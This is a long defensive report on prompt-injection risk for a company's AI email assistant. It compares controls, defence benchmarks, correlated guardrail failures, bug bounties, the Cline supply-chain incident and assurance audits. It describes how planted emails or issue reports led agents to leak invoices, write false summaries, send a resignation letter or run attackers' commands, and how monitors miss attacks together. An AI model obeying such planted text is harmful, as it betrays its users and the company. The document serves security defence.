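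The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack and an ordinary error cost the same. If an attack costs 10 times as much, the robust model can give up 8.7 points of accuracy and still break even, and at 100 times as much it can give up 48 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, since an honest borrower may repay a loan that a bank approved by mistake, while a fraudster moves the money out of reach. Their recommendation therefore depends mostly on attacks being rare. With one attack in 10,000 inputs, even a hundredfold difference in cost justifies losing only about 0.9 points of accuracy.

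They rate each type of attack for an average company, using their own judgement. They rate evasion by someone who can query the model as realistic, and extraction of training data as solvable, because differential privacy adds random noise that hides individual records. They rate white-box attacks as usually impractical, because anyone with that much access has easier options. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could instead change the diagnosis in the patient's record.

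They call poisoning unrealistic, partly because digital signatures reveal tampering with labelled data. This rating is the hardest to accept, because signatures don't reveal poisoning that happened before anyone signed the data, as in MITRE's ransomware case.

### Eight cases and the exceptions

Raff and colleagues apply the argument to eight published cases, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition check, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys could have prevented much of this fraud. In another, researchers copied a translation model for a single pair of languages. A service with more than 100 languages has about 5,000 pairs, so copying all of it would take more work than building a competing service.

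Cylance, an antivirus product with a machine learning detector, was the clearest case for a robust model. Anyone could install it at home, work out which text the detector associated with harmless software, and add that text to malware. The company could not restrict access to the model without withdrawing the product. More generally, Raff and colleagues find robust models most useful when attackers can reverse-engineer a model in this way, or when intruders have already stolen the model or its data.

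They also recommend robust models for governments, banks, and successful suppliers whose models other companies build into their products. These organisations face attackers who have large resources or stand to gain a lot. Other companies should still plan for robustness in the long term, because as ordinary security improves, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

Eight is a small number of cases, and Raff and colleagues excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone. The exclusion matters for language models because anyone can write a prompt injection by hand.

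### Agents that read untrusted text

None of the eight cases involves a language-model agent. The claim that attacks are unlikely is weak for agents that read untrusted text. The fraudster in the email company example needs only an address to write to. Raff and colleagues suggest deterring attackers by requiring a credit card or an access key, but a company can't require either from everyone who emails it.

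The attack also takes little expertise. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who had six rounds to improve each attack and saw only its success rate. Attacks succeeded 52 per cent of the time against an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

However, the claim that controls outside the model work better is well supported. Adaptive attacks have beaten most published defences against prompt injection, so the company can't buy a robust model. An agent also does most of its damage through actions, which other software can block. The advice to look outside the model therefore suits agents, even though attacks on them are neither rare nor difficult.

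### Seven controls

Every control in this table reduces at least one part of the company's expected loss: the number of attempts (n), the chance that each succeeds (p) or the average loss (h).

| Control | Example for the email assistant | Reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | It can't search files or send mail while summarising the inbox | p and h | Employees must split some requests in two |
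| Separating instructions from data | The employee's request fixes the steps before the model reads any mail | p | Tasks fail if their steps depend on what the mail contains |
| Human approval | An employee confirms any file going to a new outside address | p | Interruptions |
| Rate limits | It can send five files a day to new addresses | h | Delays on busy days |
| Independent verification | Staff phone a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details | p | Staff time |
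| Input provenance | Software tracks where each address came from and rejects those found in strangers' mail | p | Some legitimate replies fail |
| Reversible actions | Outgoing files wait ten minutes, and deleted mail stays recoverable | h | Delay |

Rate limits on senders can also reduce n, but a fraudster can open new mail accounts cheaply. Reversible actions help only if somebody notices the problem in time, and nobody can recall an invoice that a stranger has already read.

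Human approval works badly if people have to approve too much. Suppose the assistant sends 200 messages a day, 250 working days a year. If employees have to approve every message, they will see 50,000 requests a year, of which only two or three will be fraudulent at the company's tolerance limit. Employees will soon stop reading the requests. If only files going to new outside addresses need approval, there may be 500 requests a year, and an employee has a reasonable chance of spotting the fraudulent ones. Each request should also show the actual file and address, because a manipulated model could describe them misleadingly.

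Provenance tracking depends on correct labels. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that most designs trust whatever the user types. If an employee pastes a stranger's message into a request, the software will label the stranger's instructions as the employee's own.

### The email assistant with controls in place

Suppose the company adopts three rules. While the assistant reads incoming mail, it can only produce text. It searches files with the permissions of the employee who asked, and prepares drafts instead of sending them. The mail server blocks finance files from going to outside addresses unless an employee has chosen both the file and the recipient by hand.

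| Attack | What the rules prevent | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's message | The model can't find or send invoices while summarising it | A false summary, such as a claim that a supplier has changed banks |
| A document planted with a stolen password | The mail server won't send the invoices to the intruder | Invoice details in the text of a draft that an employee sends unread |
| A tampered software package | The stolen credentials can't send mail if the mail server made them read-only | The criminals can read every mailbox those credentials open |

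The invoice details get through because the mail server checks attachments but not message text. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes, an injected instruction can leak data in a plausible message from any system allowed to send mail, so software has to check where the data came from as well as which tool the agent uses. The company could treat anything the assistant writes after opening a finance file as finance data, which would stop the leak but also block many harmless replies.

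Rules about the assistant's actions can't prevent a false summary, so staff need to verify new bank details by phone, whether the details came from a person or the assistant. To limit the harm from the tampered package, the company can issue credentials that expire quickly and open only one mailbox at a time. Rules inside the assistant's software wouldn't help, because the package runs on the same server and could bypass them.

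The assistant also becomes less useful. It can no longer answer a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice by itself, or read a meeting request and add it to the calendar. If ten requests a day each need five more minutes of an employee's time, the company loses about 208 hours a year, or £6,250 at £30 an hour. The rules are worth this cost if they remove even a fifth of an expected loss of £50,000. They might not be worth it for a company that receives few fraudulent messages.

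### Declining an action and being unable to take it

An ordinary test can't distinguish a model that declines to send an invoice from a mail server that blocks it, because no invoice goes out in either case. The difference matters because the next fraudulent message may get the model to send one, while the mail server will apply the same rule again. An advisory published by the trade publication SC Media recommends testing what happens when the model cooperates with the attacker. To do this, the company could replace the model with a short script that requests every forbidden action, then check that the surrounding software blocks them all.

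Such a test needs far fewer attempts than the 598 required to support a 0.5 per cent limit on the model's behaviour, because a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request every time. Engineers can test each kind of request once and read the code to see how it handles the others.

Security engineers call software that enforces such rules a reference monitor, an idea from the 1970s. It has to check every action, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. It is easy to leave some actions unchecked. If the assistant can't email a stranger but can invite one to a meeting, it can put the invoice details in the invitation. An attack that uses only actions the policy permits will also still work.

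### What secure designs cost

Several research systems apply these ideas to agents. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. It labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers and checks the labels whenever the program uses a tool. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. DRIFT plans the steps in advance and uses a language model to judge departures from the plan. Tool Filter removes tools that seem unnecessary for the request.

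Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested these designs, along with filters and prompt-based defences, on 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. All the tasks required the agent to adjust its plan to what it found, and to follow at least one harmless instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in. In AgentDojo, the older benchmark, only 6 of 97 tasks required such planning. These are the results with GPT-4o:

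| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63% | 56% | 31% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Tool Filter | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
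| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |

CaMeL's zero attack success rate is not much of an achievement here, because its agent completed no tasks. Its program couldn't allow for steps that became necessary only later. Tool Filter removed tools that the agent needed, and Progent had trouble assigning permissions among more than 30 tools. DRIFT offered the best compromise, but it still reduced the number of completed tasks by over 40 per cent.

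The test was unusually hard for designs that restrict actions, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, the usual way to handle an unexpected step. Many of the email assistant's tasks, such as summarising the inbox, also have predictable steps.

CaMeL's results in other tests depend heavily on the task and the model. *Adaptive Evaluation* quotes a test on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model, in which CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. *AgentSys* (2026), which introduces a competing design, reports that on the same benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed less than half as many tasks as an undefended agent, even without attacks.

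Completion rates under attack should be interpreted with some caution. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that AgentDojo sometimes replaces the text a task depends on with the attack. In one case, the injected text overwrote the bill that the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent could not have completed the task with any defence.

Li and colleagues used one standard attack, so their results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapts. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0 to 28 per cent, but against DRIFT only from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent. Against Progent, the adaptive attack succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time. DRIFT reduced task completion by 18 percentage points compared with an undefended agent, while Progent reduced it by at most 7 points on any of the models tested.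 CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Both teams include people who helped design some of the defences they tested, including DRIFT.

The wording of the user's request also strongly affected how often attacks succeeded. When users fully specified the action, the standard attack succeeded against an undefended agent 43 per cent of the time. When they left the choice of action to outside content, for example by telling the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, it succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Filters helped less with such requests because an attack could look like an ordinary item on the list. Progent and DRIFT kept attack success to 11 per cent or less, partly because they often limited the agent to reading. The email company could reduce its risk at almost no cost by discouraging requests like "deal with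 my inbox".

*Adaptive Evaluation* describes a smaller test of Progent, which LaunchSafe, a start-up that develops agent security tools, ran with a weak open model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an adaptive attack did no better. However, task completion under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. In office tasks, no attack had succeeded even without Progent, so it added no protection against the attack used, yet completion fell from 56 to 29 per cent. The test covered only eight user tasks in each of three settings and one kind of adaptive attack.

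### Why guardrails fail together

A company might prefer to stack several cheap guardrails, hoping that each catches what the others miss. As with the three mail filters earlier, multiplying their miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if their errors are independent.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether guardrails make independent errors, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent. They both missed the same 5.2 per cent, about half of each judge's misses, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on only 1.1 per cent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4 per cent by itself, but only 1.3 per cent got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

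Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

Equivalent layers = ln(P) / ln(g)

The effective number of independent layers is ln(P) / ln(g), where P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer missed and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. By this measure, the two judges were equivalent to ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 independent layers, while the rules and the judge together were equivalent to about 2.1.

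Judges can fail together without sharing any particular flaw, because some actions are hard for all of them. Suppose one dangerous action in ten is hard to recognise, and each judge misses 60 per cent of the hard ones and 5 per cent of the rest. Each judge then misses 10.5 per cent overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, two judges both miss 0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.8 per cent of dangerous actions, more than three times the 1.1 per cent given by multiplying their overall miss rates. Yang estimated that shared difficulty explained between 32 and 62 per cent of the excess, depending on how it was measured. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) similarly found that seven defences against jailbreaks did not fail independently, but couldn't attribute this to particular combinations of mechanisms.

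Adding more layers may therefore help little. In that study, one filter reduced the attack success rate from 74 to 3 per cent, another defence reduced it to 65 per cent, and the other five had no clear effect. A different attack method got past that filter 19 per cent of the time, even with a much smaller search budget.

A rule layer is useful only where its rules fit the task. Yang's rule layer missed 53 per cent on a set of cloud computing actions that its rules weren't written for. The tests also didn't prove that the rules and judges fail independently, and they didn't include an adaptive attacker, who could succeed much more often than these figures suggest. The email company should choose a second layer for how differently it works from the first, and rely on the mail server's rule to prevent the losses it can't accept.

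The miss rates also depend on what happens to doubtful cases. One judge in Yang's tests missed 1.4 per cent of dangerous actions if sending an action to a human reviewer counted as catching it, but 9.8 per cent if it didn't. The email company would get the lower rate only if somebody read those cases and always made the right decision.

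## Testing, monitoring and repair in production

Someone has to read those doubtful cases for as long as the assistant runs. The company also has to keep its test results and tolerance limit up to date, because both the assistant and its attackers change.

### From the release test to a repair

The email assistant can no longer send mail by itself, so an attack now succeeds if it produces a false summary or gets finance details into a draft. The company keeps its limit of 0.5 per cent and runs its 598 tests on the complete product, with the model version, permissions and filters that employees will use.

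It then switches the assistant on for 20 of its 400 employees. A staged release limits the damage from a mistake and may reveal faults such as a wrong permission, but it shows very little about resistance to attack. If the year's 500 fraudulent messages are spread evenly across employees, those 20 people receive about two a month. If neither succeeds in a given month, the company can rule out only success rates above 78 per cent. It would learn more if its red team sent test attacks to the pilot group.

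Once the assistant is in general use, someone has to watch for failures. The NCSC advises owners to log the requests a model receives and to plan how they would recognise a sudden rise in errors, since they can't rely on the model to identify one. For each summary, the email company should keep the original messages, the model version, the system prompt, the output and any action the model requested. Refused actions are especially informative. The model has no reason to search the company's files while summarising an inbox, so if it tries to, a message has probably influenced it. Because the search was refused, the company learns this without losing anything. The logs contain private mail, so they need protection too.

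A false summary doesn't trigger a refusal. Suppose the company adds a detector that catches 90 per cent of manipulated summaries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If two or three of the year's 50,000 summaries are manipulated, the detector catches about two of them and raises about 500 false alarms. That many false alarms would cause the same problem as requiring approval for every message. If only 1,000 summaries mention bank details, checking just those reduces the false alarms to about ten.

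The first warning may come from an employee who phones a supplier about its new bank account and learns that the supplier hasn't changed banks. The security team then has to work out whether the model followed hidden instructions or accurately summarised a dishonest email. It finds hidden instructions in the log. To contain the attack, the team removes the message from other inboxes and stops payments to the new account. It also makes a quick repair outside the model, changing the software to replace bank details in summaries with a link to the original message. Meanwhile, the model's supplier trains a new version to ignore such instructions.

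The attack worked in 6 of 20 runs on the old version and in none of 20 on the new one. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, the chance of 20 failed attacks in a row would be less than 1 in 1,000 (0.7²⁰), so the retraining almost certainly helped. But 20 tests are far too few to support the 0.5 per cent limit, and the 598 earlier results apply only to the old version. The company therefore has to repeat the full test, rerun its collection of past attacks, and check that the new version still writes useful summaries. The directors can then decide whether to accept the residual risk again.

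### When to reopen the assessment

The company shouldn't wait for an incident before it reassesses the system. Each of these events can change the number of attempts (n), the chance that each succeeds (p) or the average loss (h):

| Event | What it can change | What the company should redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | p | The full test, including past attacks |
| New tool or permission | p and h | The map of attack paths, and tests of the new actions |
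| New data source | n, p and h | The list of entry points, and tests with instructions planted in that source |
| Newly published attack | p | Tests with that attack and variants of it |
| New kind of attacker | n and p | The threat model and the limit |

The company can require an assessment before adding a tool or a data source, because it decides when to add them. It can't control when researchers publish an attack or a criminal group takes an interest, so somebody has to watch for both.

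A newly published attack can push an unchanged system over its threshold. Suppose attacks on the assistant succeed 0.1 per cent of the time when the company tests it. Six months later, someone publishes a template that works 5 per cent of the time, and fraudsters use it in one attempt in ten. The average success rate becomes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 per cent. With 500 attempts a year and a loss of £20,000 per success, the expected annual loss rises from £10,000 to £59,000, above the £50,000 the company tolerates.

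### Vassilev's three recommendations

The operating advice that accompanies Vassilev's proof about guardrails is useful, even though the proof doesn't establish that every guardrail fails. NIST lists three elements in its June 2026 announcement. Red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, ideally finding them before attackers do. Developers keep updating guardrails against the prompts the red teams find. Organisations build resilience so that they can limit the impact of a successful attack and recover quickly.

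The search for prompts that beat the guardrail has to continue because nobody can finish it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 fragments, and Vassilev notes that current models accept far longer ones. Updating the guardrail can help because prompts that beat the old one may fail against the new one, and the proof doesn't give attackers a way to construct others. The benefit is modest, since adaptive attackers have beaten many defences whose designers already knew the standard attacks. Resilience matters more for the email company because it still helps when an attack nobody anticipated succeeds.

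OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the first two activities in a product already in use. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a language model to attack this agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator returns a record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacking model then revises the injection and retries, several times if necessary.

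OpenAI found attacks on its Atlas agent that unfolded over tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies it had not seen in human red teaming or outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses records of attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

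OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. Its attacking model has the advantage of seeing the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI expects the attacking model to improve as the underlying language models improve, but outside attackers can benefit from better models too. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and aims to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation".

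### Measuring the attacker's cost

Vassilev similarly aims to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. He also describes this as making attacks "financially prohibitive", which would deter a fraudster but not necessarily a state.

The email company can measure part of this cost. Suppose its testers cost £400 a day and take three days on average to find a working attack, or £1,200. After an update, new testers of similar skill need nine days, or £3,600. The update has made attacks harder for people like these testers. But someone with a better idea might succeed in an hour, and the company cannot find out the least any attacker would have to spend.

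The cost of finding an attack also matters less when attackers can reuse it. An attack that costs £3,600 to find and earns £500 from each victim isn't worth developing for one company, but it earns £500,000 if it works on 1,000 companies with the same assistant. Vassilev notes that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system that shares it. A supplier therefore has to compare the attacker's cost with the total possible gain across all its customers.

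Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, offer another rough measure. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack on a flagship product's AI features that changes a victim's account or data. If someone claims the reward, at least one person thought the flaw was worth finding for roughly that amount. If nobody does, the attack may be too expensive to find, researchers may not have looked, or someone may have sold it elsewhere.

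Bounties also change for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of an attack. Google cut some rewards for Chrome flaws to a tenth of what they were, and SecurityWeek reports that Google phased out certain bonuses after a surge in AI-driven submissions. Finding such flaws may have become cheaper, or Google may have had too many reports to process. So a company can use bounties to track whether attacks are getting harder for a particular group of testers, but it can't use them to prove that attacks cost more than any attacker can spend.

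### Disclosure and bug bounties

Vulnerability disclosure lets outsiders report a flaw privately, so the maker can repair it before the details become public. For ordinary software, the maker can usually reproduce the flaw and release a patch. With language models, even deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability can be hard.

Microsoft rates the severity of AI vulnerabilities mainly by their effect on security, but also considers how easy they are to exploit. It rates a prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without any user interaction. If the user has to click something, the rating falls to Important. For attacks that extract information through the model, the rating depends on how sensitive the information is, so reconstructing confidential training records is Important but reconstructing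 public ones is Low. Microsoft doesn't treat the extraction of a system prompt as a vulnerability. For harmful or offensive content, it decides only whether a report is within scope and assigns no severity.

The email company would have to use some judgement in applying these categories. For example, if a planted message makes the assistant leak an invoice while summarising an inbox, the company has to decide whether the employee's request for a summary counts as interaction. Like the scores for attack paths, a severity rating doesn't show how often anyone will attack.

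Jailbreaks are harder for bounty programmes to handle. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that Google initially excluded them because they usually affect only the attacker's own session, a model might have infinitely many, and it is hard to tell whether two are the same, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme but invites researchers to look for some kinds in private campaigns. Excluding jailbreaks makes a bounty programme easier to run, but Google acknowledged that they have real negative effects.

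Reported flaws can also be hard to reproduce. Google's staff can't always tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the flaw appears only about once in 100 tries. At that rate, a tester who tries 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of missing the flaw, and would need 299 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Google adds that differences between related models, or later adjustments to the same model, can make a flaw disappear and reappear.

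OpenAI (2026) sets a simpler rule in the safety programme it launched in March. To qualify, an attack in which planted text hijacks a user's agent must work at least half the time. An attack that works half the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so staff can check reports quickly. But the rule excludes an attack that works one time in ten, even though a fraudster who sends ten independent messages has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The email company tolerates only 0.5 per cent, so its own reporting scheme should accept much less reliable attacks.

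Published results show that these bounty programmes find problems. In the first year after Google added generative AI to its bounties in October 2023, it received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make changes, similar to the rate for Google's programmes in general. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a dedicated AI programme and a live event in Tokyo that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. SecurityWeek reports that Google paid more than $890,000 in AI bounties in 2025, about 5 per cent of the $17 million it paid for flaws of all kinds. Google also changed its rules and held events to attract researchers, so the increase in payments since the first year isn't evidence that its AI products became less secure.

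### Partial fixes and shared flaws

Even an accepted report may lead only to a partial fix, as Musser and colleagues expected. Retraining may stop the reported message but not a reworded one, and it may lower the attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. A bounty programme that marks such a report as "fixed" would mislead the email company, which needs to know which versions the supplier tested, how often the attack and its variants still work, and what other controls to keep.

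Publishing an attack is riskier when the fix is only partial, since the details may help someone find a variant that still works. Google asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish, but doesn't try to control what they disclose. Keeping the report secret also carries risk, because other products may have the same weakness. The NCSC warns that attackers can develop an attack on one model and use it on another adapted from the same parent model, especially if they know which parent it was.

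Fortune (2025) reports that the browser company Brave, which had earlier disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser, warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to attacks such as indirect prompt injection. Repairing Comet could remove one way of exploiting that weakness, but other makers would still have to examine their own browsers. A customer such as the email company might never hear about the report, so its contracts should require suppliers to pass on warnings about the models and software they provide.

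### The Cline incident

The case of Cline, an AI coding agent, shows how a repair can fail. On 21 December 2025 its developers began using Anthropic's model Claude to sort the problem reports that users post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Any GitHub user could post a report, and the model could run commands while reading it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, reports that a planted instruction could have made the model run an attacker's commands, and that shared storage then offered a route to the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

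The security researcher Adnan Khan found the vulnerability and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Nobody at Cline dealt with the report. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists suspected testing by an attacker on 31 January and a last, unanswered email from Khan on 7 February. Khan published the vulnerability on 9 February, 39 days after reporting it. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the automated process and began replacing its credentials.

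When Cline replaced its credentials for npm, the public registry that distributes its command-line tool, it deleted the wrong access token and left the exposed one active. It then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of the tool, which also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent mentioned earlier.

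*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged this version 14 minutes after its release. Its monitoring system detected the added installation step. It also detected that a user account had published the version by hand, whereas earlier releases came from an automated process that left a verifiable record of their origin. The version still stayed available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline published a clean version and revoked the token. The early detection protected only people who learned of the warning and acted on it.

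Cline and StepSecurity disagree about how dangerous the added software was. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as legitimate and says it posed no security risk. Likhith calls it an exceptionally valuable foothold for an attacker, because it runs continuously and can have access to files, passwords and the command line. Cline has a reason to play down the incident, and StepSecurity sells products that detect such releases. An unrequested agent with those permissions was a risk even if nobody misused it, but Rizwan reports no theft of user data.

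Cline then examined every release from 21 December to 17 February on its four distribution channels and found no other unauthorised version. None of its repairs required a more robust model. It removed the AI sorting process and decided that any future version could only read data and could not run commands. It barred processes that handle publishing credentials from using the shared storage, and replaced permanent npm tokens with a system that links each release to its source. Staff must now test whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page. Cline was also setting up a formal process for handling vulnerability reports, with response deadlines.

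Monitoring caught the unauthorised release, but not the conditions that allowed it. Khan's report went unanswered for weeks, the suspected test activity prompted no known response, and Cline thought it had revoked the exposed token eight days before the token actually stopped working. A trial attack on the sorting process could have revealed the excessive permissions before release, and trying to use the old token would have shown that it still worked.

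Customers could also have avoided the unauthorised version of Cline by waiting two days before installing new package versions. Likhith recommends this delay as a default because most attacks of this kind come to light within the first 24 hours. A company with such a rule also needs a way to install urgent security fixes sooner.

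## Assurance cases, audits and legal duties

Cline relied on a management page that couldn't show whether its exposed token still worked. Anyone who writes an assurance case has to explain why each piece of evidence supports the claim, which gives others a chance to catch this kind of mistake.

### How an assurance case works

Engineers have long written assurance cases about accidents, usually called safety cases, and British regulation requires them for nuclear energy. Dong, Huang and colleagues adapted the method to machines that depend on trained models, such as underwater robots, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). Their cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. An argument is an explanation of why smaller claims or pieces of evidence are enough to establish a larger claim. Any assumption the argument relies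 on becomes a side-claim that needs its own support.

Their template starts from the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Nobody can test that directly, so they replace it with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. The replacement works only if meeting the requirements makes the system safe enough. To support this side-claim, the writer has to show that the requirements are clear, cover every known hazard, and fit an accepted principle of tolerable risk. For a new medical device in the United States, for example, the principle is that the device must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

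The next step is to divide the system's requirements among its components, which Dong and colleagues do with fault trees. Engineers start with the harm they want to avoid and work backwards through the failures that could cause it. They join failures with AND if all of them have to happen, and with OR if any one is enough.

Suppose the email company applied its 0.5 per cent limit to payments into the wrong account. Such a payment happens only if the assistant writes a false summary and staff skip the phone call to the supplier. If staff skip the call at most 10 per cent of the time, the assistant can write false summaries for up to 5 per cent of fraudulent messages, because 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

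Dividing the limit in this way also reduces the number of tests from 598 to 108. For 95 per cent confidence in both figures together, the company needs 97.5 per cent confidence in each, which takes 72 fraudulent messages without a false summary and 36 false summaries without a skipped call. But the staff must be tested with the kind of false summary that a successful attack produces. For example, a fraudster might get the assistant to add that someone has already confirmed the new account by phone, and staff who would check a cruder summary might believe that one.

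Dong and colleagues measure a classifier's reliability by the probability λ that it mislabels the next input:

λ = Σ Op(x) × I(x)

Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues use a sample of data to estimate the operational profile, which is the set of probabilities Op(x) for all inputs. They then estimate how often the classifier mislabels inputs close to each item in the sample, and give more weight to the regions that inputs will come from most often.

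This measure suits accidents better than attacks, because attackers choose their inputs. An argument about attacks therefore needs a threat model instead of an operational profile, and the success rate of testers who were trying to break the system.

### A short case for the email assistant

The company's main claim is that its assistant stays within the tolerance threshold of 0.5 per cent against a fraudster who can only send mail. Five subclaims support it:

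| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold keeps expected losses within £50,000 a year | Counts of fraudulent messages, and an estimate of £20,000 per success | More than 500 attempts a year, or letting the assistant pay bills |
| Attacks succeed no more than 0.5 per cent of the time | 598 independent tests of the complete product, with no successes | A kind of message that works more often |
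| The tests resemble real attacks | The threat model, and records of how testers adapted to the defences | A newly published technique that nobody tried |
| The assistant in use is the one the company tested | Records of the model version, permissions and filters | An unannounced update from the supplier |
| The company will notice if any of this changes | Logs, and drills with planted test messages | A drill message that nobody detects |

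The company should fill in the last column before it has results to defend, and decide who will act on each entry. Dong and colleagues also propose repeatedly re-estimating the main quantities in their argument while the system runs.

The company can also use the subclaims to see where more evidence would help. The tests give 95 per cent confidence only if they resemble real attacks. If the company thinks there is a one in five chance that its testers missed an important kind of attack, it can't be much more than 80 per cent confident in the main claim. Another 300 tests of the same kind would raise the 95 per cent to 99 per cent but leave the 80 per cent unchanged, so the company would learn more by hiring different testers.

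*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) sketches an assurance case for language models in Goal Structuring Notation, a popular way to diagram such cases. It covers both resistance to attack and compliance with EU law. These claims need separate evidence because a company can test and document a system exactly as the law requires, and a new attack can still succeed against it.

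The company writes the assurance case because it wants to use the assistant, so it has little reason to look hard for conditions that would defeat the case. Someone else needs to look for them.

### What an outside auditor can check

An auditor can examine the company's process, its controls or its test results, or can attack the system independently. Each requires different access:

| What the auditor checks | Access needed | What the auditor can still miss |
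|---|---|---|
| Process | Policies, meeting records and interviews | A careful process that produces a weak system |
| Controls | Settings, logs and a test account | Attacks that use only permitted actions |
| Test results | Every test record, including failures, and the software used to run the tests | Attacks that the testers never tried |
| Resistance to new attacks | A running copy of the complete system, and permission to attack it | Attacks that take more skill, time or money than the auditor has |

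At the email company, an auditor of the process would confirm that the directors approved the 0.5 per cent limit before seeing any results. An auditor of the controls would use a test account to try to send a finance file to an outside address. To check the test results, the auditor would search the 598 messages for repeated templates and rescore a sample to see whether the company had missed any successful attacks.

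Full records matter because a summary can hide serious mistakes. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes developers who report a model's performance on its training data instead of on new data. The final figure would look normal, but an auditor who knew which data the developers used for training could find the error.

Some published checklists deal mostly with process. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes checks on whether anyone has carried out red teaming and stress tests. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports, so a provider could truthfully answer yes even if its report showed serious failures.

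An independent attack gives the most direct evidence but is the hardest to arrange. The email company rents its model, so the auditor may also need the supplier's permission. The auditor can use an invented inbox to avoid reading private mail, but the test assistant must have the same permissions and filters as the real one. The audit report should state how many people attacked the system, for how long, and what they knew about it.

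Audits of the most advanced AI developers seldom go this far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies 12 companies had published on managing catastrophic risks. G42, an Emirati company, promised yearly external audits of its compliance with its own framework. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI provided for outside tests of its safeguards and security, but not for an audit of whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI made no firm commitment to an external audit.

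### Who pays the auditor

The company under audit commonly chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who gives a client a failing result risks losing next year's fee. A lenient audit mainly harms other people, such as suppliers whose bank details leak, and they have no say in the choice of auditor.

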